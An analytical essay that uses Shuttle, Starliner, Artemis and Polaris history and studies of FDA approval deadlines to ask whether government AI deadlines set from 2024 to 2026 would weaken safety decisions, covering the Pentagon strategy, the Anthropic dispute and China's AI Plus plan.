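Foam insulation covered the Shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but debris hit the Shuttle on every flight, and over 113 missions people came to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem.

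In October 2002, 33 seconds into a flight, foam broke off the ramp near the struts that joined the tank to the Shuttle and hit a booster. NASA had classed every earlier foam loss it had noticed from this spot as an in-flight anomaly. This time the program's control board only assigned someone to investigate, with a deadline after the next launch. The deadline later slipped until after *Columbia*'s launch. At the flight readiness review for the next mission, managers accepted with little question that the foam did not endanger the flight.

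*Columbia* lifted off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later foam from the same area hit its left wing. The engineers who studied the launch film feared damage and wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. NASA staff made three requests for pictures, but the managers declined to get any.

Program managers were telling colleagues that the foam strike posed no safety problem before anyone had analyzed it. Boeing's analysts then estimated the damage with a formula called Crater, which engineers had checked against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The analysts put the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that size. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

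Linda Ham chaired the team managing the mission and was also helping to prepare the next Shuttle flight. Most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. When she looked up the argument managers had accepted in the autumn, she wrote, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." She had attended the meeting where they accepted it and had not objected.

The Board concluded that the program had been concerned about the foam mostly because of the schedule. It wrote that the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions before *Columbia*'s launch and, more cautiously, that it "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two foam strikes.

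That caution seems right. NASA had been flying with foam losses for two decades before it set the 19 February date for Node 2, and it had labeled earlier losses as anomalies and flown again. Managers in the autumn of 2002 also had to hurry because the next flight was due to bring home a station crew before its stay passed an agreed limit of 180 days. The Node 2 date more convincingly explains why they gave the October strike a milder label, since an open anomaly might have delayed the next launch.

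*Columbia* does not fit neatly into any of the three categories of override, blocked objection and unrecognized hazard. The managers had stopped seeing foam loss as a hazard, although NASA had once written rules against it. The engineers suspected damage but did not formally object to the landing. The managers had declined to get photographs, which left the engineers with little evidence for a specific objection.

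The accident caused a delay far longer than the one or two months NASA had been trying to save. The Shuttle did not fly again until July 2005, and Node 2 reached the station in October 2007, more than three and a half years late.

### Old habits and a new check

The Board recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources, with regular checks on whether each deadline was adding risk. Some of the experts who reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again wrote, in observations published by SpaceRef, that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 changes the Board required before the next launch and had neglected the organizational failings that had made those changes necessary.

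On the July 2005 flight, another large piece of foam came off the tank and narrowly missed *Discovery*'s wing. Space.com's *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* reported that by the following spring NASA was hurrying to finish the station by 2010 and had again shipped a redesigned tank to Florida before completing its safety tests. Managers insisted that they were still willing to delay the launch.

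In one structural change that mattered later, NASA gave senior engineering, safety and medical officials, known as technical authorities, a chain of command separate from the programs they check. Program managers can still disagree with them but do not control their careers.

### Starliner's moving launch date

After retiring the Shuttle in 2011, NASA wanted two companies to carry astronauts to the station, so that it could still send crews if one stopped flying. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA gave Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion in 2014 and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had thruster failures on uncrewed tests in 2019 and 2022. It first carried astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024.

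As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed, and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers got four working again, and the spacecraft docked. NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in it.

NASA released its investigation report on 19 February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the report is 312 pages long and its section on the organization draws on 66 interviews, but many of the technical details are blacked out. Jared Isaacman, NASA's new head, presented it. He had flown twice with SpaceX and was criticizing decisions made under his predecessor, but he had little chance to shape the findings because the investigators had finished in November 2025, a month before he took office.

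Unlike Node 2, Starliner had no fixed launch date. Its managers repeatedly postponed the crewed flight, a little at a time. Over a five-year period, the program spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch. The Soviet government had postponed the N1's first flight in the same way.

Frequent postponements, which might look like caution, can stop people from starting long jobs. If a test takes nine months and the launch is always four months away, the test never seems worth the delay, even though the program may end up waiting three years. The investigators described something like this in a passage quoted by SpaceQ (2026), writing that "persistent proximity to launch" had put people under great stress and restricted the work on reducing risk.

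The thrusters are the best example. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that they might face temperatures beyond their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues," according to the report. The program had enough time between 2019 and 2024 to do more to resolve them.

### Loyalty to the second spacecraft

The three root causes in the report were NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, weak engineering integration at Boeing, and a culture that accepted more risk because NASA wanted two successful companies. Isaacman said witnesses routinely described a belief that managers in the commercial crew program, the NASA office in charge of Starliner, could succeed only if the spacecraft launched. NASA admitted that wanting two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during the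 flight and just after it.

That aim was partly a safety measure, since a second spacecraft protects crews if the first one fails. Boeing's managers had a contract to protect, as Thiokol's had in 1986, but this time NASA's managers also needed the contractor to succeed. NASA was therefore less able to act as a check on Boeing.

### How the capsule came home empty

The argument about Starliner's return lasted most of the summer. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the report on this at length. The leaders of the crew program and of Boeing's operations kept saying they were ready to accept the risk and undock, which many others thought premature. Some of the people in charge had run Shuttle missions, and interviewees suspected they still thought as Shuttle managers had to, when a crew in orbit usually had nowhere safe to wait and no other way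 home.

The technical authorities, the station program and the flight operations staff disagreed and felt the program undervalued or ignored them. One interviewee compared opposing the program to "pushing a rock uphill." Others described yelling in meetings. Some thought the burden of proof had shifted from Boeing to NASA, much as it had shifted to Thiokol's engineers the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

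This time the people with doubts did not have to give in. According to the report, it took "governance intervention" to get more data analyzed before the final decision, apparently meaning that the doubters had to rely on NASA's formal decision rules because persuasion had failed. Engineers fired thrusters on the ground at White Sands in New Mexico. Personnel changes on Boeing's team also made the discussions more productive. NASA then decided to send Starliner back without its crew, and it landed in September 2024. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

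Starliner landed safely, so its astronauts would probably have survived the trip. But another thruster failed during the descent, leaving a single thruster to control the capsule in one direction, and a crew on board would have died if that one had failed too.

The technical authorities therefore kept a disagreement open long enough to get evidence to people who could act on it, which nobody managed in 1986 or 2003. It helped a great deal that the crew could wait on the station while another company sent a spacecraft. The policy that had made NASA too tolerant of Starliner's faults also gave it this alternative. It is hard to say whether the same officials would have prevailed if Starliner had been the crew's only way home.

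Another safeguard failed when NASA did not declare a mishap after the docking. A declaration would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, says many employees believed the only goal was to find a way to bring the crew back on Starliner. Isaacman declared the mishap twenty months late. He blamed the earlier failure to declare it on pressure inside NASA to keep Boeing involved and flights on track, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026).

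NASA had planned another uncrewed Starliner flight for April 2026. Isaacman said he did not want to repeat the "endless target launch dates." In June the flight still had no date, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that it could be up to a year away.

### A presidential date for the Moon

Isaacman can leave Starliner without a date, but he cannot do the same for Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a landing by 2028, the last full year of his term.

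Officials also justify the hurry by pointing to China, which aims to land its own astronauts by 2030. In a statement quoted by Discover's *Major Changes to NASA’s Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions* (2026), Isaacman cited "credible competition from our greatest geopolitical adversary" and concluded that NASA had to move faster. But if China lands no earlier than 2030, an American landing in 2029, a year after the president's date, might still come first.

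NASA's record on the nearer Artemis dates is fairly good. The first flight, in late 2022, had no crew, and its Orion capsule came back with chunks of charred material missing from the heat shield. Engineers took about two years to determine that gas trapped in the material had cracked it, and they reproduced the cracking on the ground. NASA postponed the first crewed flight, Artemis II, and changed its reentry path rather than replace the heat shield already on the capsule.

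This choice resembled the one NASA made after Apollo 6, when it put a crew on a rocket with repairs that had never flown. NASA delayed Artemis II again after a hydrogen leak during a fueling test in early February 2026, and a second test that month revealed a fault in the rocket's helium flow. The mission launched on 1 April and took four astronauts safely around the Moon. Their safe return is some evidence that the heat shield decision was sound, but NASA had also flown the Shuttle safely 24 times before it lost *Challenger*.

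### An extra test and the same deadline

Until February 2026, NASA planned to land a crew on the Moon on the next flight, Artemis III. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the outside body that Congress ordered NASA to set up after the Apollo 1 fire, considered this too risky. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel doubted in its report on 2025 that SpaceX could finish its new Starship and test refueling in orbit in time. It recommended that NASA reexamine the mission's goals and perhaps spread its many "firsts" over several flights.

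The panel released the report on 25 February. Two days later Isaacman turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. NASA could hardly have redesigned the program in two days, so it must already have been considering the change. The warning was also easy to accept, because NASA did not have a lander ready. Still, managers added a test they could have skipped, whereas Korolev went without a test stand for the N1's first stage.

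The new plan kept 2028 for the landing, however. In October, NASA (2026) confirmed that date and a 2027 date for Artemis III. On Artemis III, Blue Origin is to launch a test version of its lander, NASA the crew in Orion, and SpaceX a test version of Starship, all in quick succession. The launches depend on one another, as the flights before Node 2 did. If each rocket had an 80 percent chance of being ready in time, all three would be ready only about half the time.

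The landers are further from ready. Both companies' designs require transferring very cold propellants between spacecraft in orbit, which nobody had done as of May 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). Starship had flown only suborbital tests. Blue Origin's rocket had flown three times, and investigators were looking into a fault on the latest flight. Next Wave Wire's *NASA Alters Course in Moon Push* (2026) reported that NASA's inspector general had found that both companies were having technical and integration problems.

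So far NASA has responded mainly by simplifying the mission and paying for alternatives. Both companies have simplified their landing plans, and NASA has kept both landers in contention for the first landing. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that NASA is also developing a lighter spacesuit for the early moonwalks. These are sensible ways to protect a date without cutting safety work. NASA also says it has roughly halved the time needed to prepare the hardware for Artemis III. That could be real efficiency, but the Node 2 managers also reported saving days, and took some of them from tests.

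Technical authority, the safeguard that helped most on Starliner, may be getting weaker. Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists it among the pressures that worried the safety panel, along with the loss of experienced staff and unstable budgets. In 2024 the technical authorities argued against a program's leaders. If they object to a Moon landing in 2028, they will also be arguing against a president's deadline, and the safest choice may be to wait until after he has left office.

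## 2024 to 2026: dates and targets that governments have set for AI

None of the main policies that the American and Chinese governments have published since 2024 sets a target year for building human-level AI, although President Trump has set one for NASA to land on the Moon. Officials in both countries have set many dates for AI, mostly for using it. They may also have secret programs, since the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 has a classified annex of projects that the defense secretary wants to speed up.

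People often call all of this a government-led race, but governments can be involved in quite different ways:

- They can buy AI. A government is then a customer. It can bargain over terms, but the company decides what to build and when to release it.
- They can urge companies on. Officials offer money, data or lighter rules and talk about beating a rival, but the companies still set their own dates.
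- They can run development. Officials choose the goal and the date, pay for most of the work and approve the major steps. Private companies may still do the building, as they did for Apollo.

Published evidence shows that both governments buy a lot of AI and often urge its development. They also run some AI programs, but there is no good public evidence that either one runs the development of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems.

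### The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The top one was for the American government to lead a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission defined AGI roughly as a system at least as good as people at every kind of mental task.

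This would have been a crash program, but the proposal had no completion date and no detailed plan for investing the money. The commission can only advise, so Congress would have had to create the program. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, reported that both parties wanted to outcompete China and that neither Congress nor the new administration intended to regulate the AI industry much. Politicians could share the commission's goal of winning without wanting the government to do the work itself. The two large initiatives that followed, the Genesis Mission and the Pentagon's strategy, did not set up a project to build AGI.

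### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for using AI in scientific research. According to the American Institute of Physics, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the mission would call on the country's brightest minds and industries much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo had.

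The Department of Energy (2025) wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This goal is much vaguer than building a bomb or landing on the Moon, so it will be hard to prove in 2035 that the department has failed.

The nearer deadlines are more precise. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, a law firm's summary, gives the rest of the timetable: 90 days to identify the available federal computers, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 240 days to review the government's robotic laboratories. By day 270 (21 August 2026), the department was supposed to show the platform working on at least one of the challenges.

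A president set these dates, and the round numbers look more like administrative habit than an estimate of the work. But they could hardly have put anyone under the kind of pressure NASA's managers felt over Node 2. The White House's official text only requires the department to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only if it has the money, so Wright could have missed 21 August without disobeying the order. The demonstration did not depend on passing a safety test, but that wording would have let him delay it for one.

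In December 2025, officials met representatives of 24 technology companies, who signed memorandums of understanding to advance the Genesis mission, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*. Anthropic and xAI, which both develop frontier models, attended. The government runs Genesis, but the program is for using AI in science, and the order's deadlines do not apply to the companies' own models.

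### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Pentagon's strategy has firmer dates and says more about risk. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sent it to senior military leaders on 9 January 2026 as a memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and set several deadlines:

- By 8 February, each military department, combatant command and defense agency had to choose at least three AI projects to follow seven "pace-setting" ones.
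- By 8 July, officials had to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into the department's contracts for AI services.
- By 9 July, the seven projects had to give their first demonstrations to military users.

One of the seven is developing AI agents to support decisions in battle, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

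Hegseth also told the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that it could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), so the new target is about 18 times faster.

Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use a new model within 30 days of its release, and he made this ability a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He did not order the military to use every new model that soon. The 30 days start only when a company releases a model, so the target sets no deadline for finishing one, but it can hurry the people who have to check and install the model afterwards. If the department bought from four companies and each released a new model every three months, a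 new model would arrive about every three weeks, before the 30 days for the previous one were up.

Hegseth did not make the 30-day target depend on any safety test. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend, and that is the natural reading here. But Hegseth did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" for policies that agree with each other, so he may have been thinking partly of officials who wait until every office agrees. Either way, he told his staff in advance and in writing that speed should usually win, whereas historians still have to guess what Khrushchev wanted from Nedelin on the telephone.

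Hegseth also gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. His memo calls for eliminating "blockers" in testing, evaluation, certification and other areas. He may have meant the paperwork that slows tests down, but the wording could also cover the tests themselves. NASA's managers needed a waiver to fly with a booster joint that broke the agency's rules, and the Pentagon's board exists to grant waivers so that projects can move faster.

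Under the memo, an office that refuses to share data with the chief digital and AI office must justify its refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can settle the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. Both officials also receive monthly progress reports, which must include figures on how fast the projects deploy AI. The memo provides no similar procedure for someone who wants to delay a model because it seems unsafe. That person could still appeal to the law or to a superior, and other Pentagon rules on testing apply unless the board waives them.

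The Pentagon is mainly a buyer of AI. Hegseth wrote that private-sector innovation was fueling the race, and he expected to use models that companies had already built. He also favored suppliers that deliver quickly, which encouraged those companies to move faster.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already arguing with a supplier about "any lawful use" when Hegseth made it a standard clause. Under the clause, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard for the department's use of force in general (Defense One, 2026).

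Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified government networks. According to a company court filing summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that work without human control.

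According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Trump and Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February 2026 that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that the matter was urgent. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. Six months is a long time to leave an urgent risk in place, though replacing software on classified networks is slow.

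Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, a district judge set aside one designation on 27 August. The judge held that the law behind it, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not apply to a company openly enforcing limits in its contract. The judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's free speech rights, according to The Vanguard USA.

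The other law covers manipulation of a product by "any person." On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority held that the company's motive did not matter. Anthropic argues that on this reading the law could apply to almost every government contractor. The company has an interest in saying so, but a ruling that disregards motive could affect other suppliers that train limits into their models. Those suppliers have some protection, because the secretary must also find that removal is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

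Urgency had already helped the government in this case earlier in the year, when the same appeals court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the lawsuit. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, the judges weighed what they saw as mainly a financial risk to the company against procurement during an active conflict.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited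 evidence for that prediction, and the September ruling stands in the meantime.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic objected to two uses of its model, not to a fault that made the model unready. The Pentagon did not order the company to build anything, and neither side was trying to meet a launch date. But a customer as large as the Pentagon can stop buying a product and also bar its other suppliers from using it in their Pentagon work. Morton Thiokol gave in to its main customer the night before *Challenger* flew, whereas Anthropic refused and lost the Pentagon's business. Other suppliers will presumably remember that when they consider refusing a demand.

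### China's targets for using AI

The Chinese government has set clearer national dates than the American one, but they concern how widely people use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its main targets are:

| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products |
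| 2030 | More than 90 percent adoption |
| 2035 | An "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" |

A company could help meet the first two targets by selling millions of copies of a modest model. The plan also supports basic research and better models, but it does not require a Chinese laboratory to reach AGI or overtake an American laboratory by any of these years.

The plan does not explain how officials should measure adoption, so local governments can report good figures without changing much, as officials often do when their superiors set a percentage target. This gap also makes the dates less dangerous than a fixed launch day, because an official who falls behind can count adoption more generously instead of skipping a test.

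The State Council's plan also calls for assessing and monitoring AI risks, warning of them early and responding to emergencies. But it does not make the adoption targets conditional on this work or specify who could postpone a target if the work were late. The National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, coordinates the plan, and ministries and local governments carry it out.

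Under AI Plus, the Chinese state mostly urges companies and local officials on, and it buys some of the products itself. It has more ways to pressure private companies than the American government does, and it publishes less about how it uses them. The plan is therefore good evidence of what Beijing publicly wants the country to do, but weaker evidence of what it asks of its best laboratories.

### Voluntary checks and talks with China

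The American government also took some steps towards more caution in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before their public release. The order's aims included protecting computer systems from attack and reducing burdensome regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the reviews as apparently a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Because the reviews are voluntary, a company that dislikes the result can presumably release its model anyway.

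On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
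- have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

These promises are sensible because the committee could hear bad news directly from an auditor, without relying on the managers responsible for a release. But none of the four promises has a date or gives the auditor the power to stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing, so each company can apparently choose its own auditor and tests. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. For now the accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

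The accord's title comes from Trump's preferred term for AI. In an order signed the same day, he told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and gave officials 60 days to propose a definition. The name does not mean that the government thinks anyone has built a machine that is smarter than people at everything.

That September Trump also met Xi Jinping, China's leader. Afterwards the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. Reporting an accident quickly could help, because a government that knows what happened is less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. But neither government announced a limit on what its companies may build or how fast.

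### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The force is a committee. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), it coordinates federal policy and will not work as a research laboratory. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* adds that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. It has no announced power to approve, delay or forbid a model.

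Its main job is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If the count began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The deadline is for advice, so missing it would not endanger anybody.

The force's reported charter includes the potentially important question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports this, but notes that the White House has not released detailed information about the group. The charter also calls for a study of the harm that excessive regulation could do.

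At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said afterwards that the group had agreed on how to ensure the companies carried out the accord, but he did not explain what would happen to a company that didn't. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's, but Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as criminals, fraudsters and foreign states, not companies that release models too soon.

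Several of the officials involved also have reasons to want speed. Emil Michael, one of the force's three vice chairs, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, the post to which Hegseth gave the Barrier Removal Board. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). They may still recommend strict rules, since people who want to win a race can also fear an accident. But Trump gave the force the task of keeping America in the lead, and it reports to him and his chief of staff. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Without a new law, a company can probably release a model against the force's advice.

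## Whether the record applies to a state-directed AI race

The warning that people draw from these accidents is an argument with four premises:

- Governments that direct or hurry AI development will set political deadlines for it.
- Political deadlines weaken decisions about safety.
- People can cut AI safety work in the same ways that rocket programs cut tests and reviews.
- The damage would be at least as hard to reverse as the damage from a rocket accident.

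The rocket programs are mostly relevant to the premise that deadlines weaken safety decisions, and even for that premise the evidence has a serious flaw. The other premises depend on what governments do and on how AI differs from rockets.

### Would governments set deadlines for AI?

One can object that they mostly haven't, since the dates that the American and Chinese governments have published mainly concern the use of AI.

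That could change quickly, as it did for Polaris, the American program to put nuclear missiles on submarines. Watson's *The Strategic Missile Submarine Force and APL's Role in Its Development* reports that in early 1957 the Navy planned to have a missile ready for testing by January 1963 and to launch one from a submerged submarine in 1965. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October. Eighteen days later the Secretary of the Navy proposed a much faster schedule, and the Secretary of Defense approved it on 9 December.

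The lack of a government deadline for human-level AI as of 2026 is weak evidence about what a government would do if it thought a rival was about to reach it first. The premise that governments set deadlines seems likely to hold for one that believes it is losing a race. It is less convincing for state direction in general, since governments also fund much research without setting a date for the results.

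### The problem with studying disasters

Historians have studied the R-16, Apollo 1, the N1 and *Challenger* closely because they went wrong, so these cases are a poor guide to how often deadlines do harm. If nine out of ten state rocket programs worked to political dates, and the dates had no effect on safety, about nine out of ten disasters would still happen in programs with political dates. To find out whether the dates matter, we would have to compare accident rates with and without them, which means also counting the programs in which nothing went wrong.

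Comparing rocket programs with and without political deadlines would be hard, because few large Cold War programs had none. But close study of one accident can still show how a deadline changed a decision. Mulloy worried that a new temperature limit might hold up launches until April, and Korolev told Chertok why he could not ask for a test stand. These facts would be just as informative if a hundred other programs had taken similar shortcuts without an accident. They are good evidence that deadlines *can* weaken safety decisions, but very little evidence of how often this happens or how much risk it adds.

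### Polaris, a crash program that met its date

Polaris is an obvious counterexample, since it was a crash program for a nuclear missile and a rival's success had set its pace. The sources disagree about the accelerated date. Watson says the first two submarines were due in early 1962, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* gives October 1960 for the warhead, and the Naval Submarine League gives December 1960 for the whole system. The date may have been moved up more than once. The first submarine, the *George Washington*, left on patrol with its missiles on 15 November 1960. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*, this was three years ahead of the original plan.

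The Navy gained much of this time by lowering its initial requirements. The first missile had a range of 1,200 miles instead of 1,500, and the longer-range version followed. The Navy had no time to design a new submarine, so shipbuilders cut an attack submarine in half during construction and inserted a section with sixteen missile tubes.

The Navy also provided the money to build Polaris quickly, which the Soviet government never did for the N1. Polaris received emergency funding priority in January 1958. It took 97 percent of the growth in the Navy's basic budget between fiscal years 1956 and 1961, and the Navy canceled two other missiles and a seaplane to help pay for it.

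Watson writes that the schedule left little opportunity for acceptance tests of the separate subsystems. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which evaluated the weapon for the Navy, therefore recommended testing the subsystems together on each new submarine in the shipyard. Navy crews would then fire a test missile from each submarine before it went on patrol. The Polaris program cut back on tests of parts but kept the integrated tests, the reverse of what happened with the N1's first stage.

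The program also allowed for failure. Its first five test flights failed, starting in September 1958, and the first complete success came in April 1959. A declassified Navy document at the National Security Archive mentions more than 60 dummy firings and other tests from the *George Washington*'s tubes. It says the Navy recommended speeding up the program because these and other tests had gone well. Speeding up a schedule after good results is much less dangerous than sticking to one after bad results.

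According to a later article by Watson, the Polaris technical director also had an independent adviser from mid-1957, Richard Kershner, who was on loan from the Applied Physics Laboratory. Kershner had a laboratory to return to and did not depend on a contract to build the missile.

Polaris met its date, but it was not safe in every respect. Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 3* describes a test in which engineers set off the warhead's explosives at a single point, as an accident might. This should have caused almost no nuclear explosion, but it produced one equivalent to 100 tons of TNT. Soon afterwards, a moratorium halted nuclear tests until 1961, so the *George Washington* went to sea before anyone could check a remedy with another full nuclear test.

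Polaris therefore shows that a political deadline doesn't have to end in disaster. Deadlines could still add risk, because a program can take a dangerous shortcut and be lucky. Polaris is also a single famous success, picked just as selectively as the four famous failures.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A better test would cover many similar decisions, including the ones that turned out well. Drug approvals come closer. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to decide on most applications within a fixed period. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

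In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in it, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both versions:

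| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drugs in the revised study | 88 | 226 |
| Severe safety problems, original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Severe safety problems, revised figures | 15% | 5% |

A severe problem meant that the drug either left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. On the revised figures, drugs approved near the deadline were three times as likely to have a severe problem. But 85 percent of them had none, so even when a deadline triples the risk, a severe problem usually doesn't follow.

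The percentages are also based on few drugs, roughly 13 in one group and 11 in the other, so errors in the data matter a lot. If four of those 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" of them too.

In a follow-up study, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that the FDA's decisions piled up just before its deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear errors and ignored other obvious explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had written the agency's response in 2008,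 so he had a reason to defend its record, but that doesn't make his criticism wrong. The dispute leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

Some support comes from deadlines that no law or agency had set. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.64 percent of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved before such dates later had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths.

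The study tested other explanations and found no sign that the December drugs were more complicated or that companies timed their applications to get a hasty review. The effect was stronger in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December. But reports of side effects are a rough measure of safety, partly because a popular drug attracts more of them. Quick approval may also have helped patients in ways the study could not measure.

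On balance, these studies make it more likely that deadlines weaken safety decisions to some extent. Regulators who hurry to finish pending reviews before a holiday are acting somewhat as Nedelin did before 7 November, though they have less at stake personally. However, a drug reviewer judges someone else's finished product, while engineers who are running late can also damage the product itself. The drug studies are therefore more relevant to the people who would test and approve AI models than to those who would build them.

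### How AI safety work differs from rocket testing

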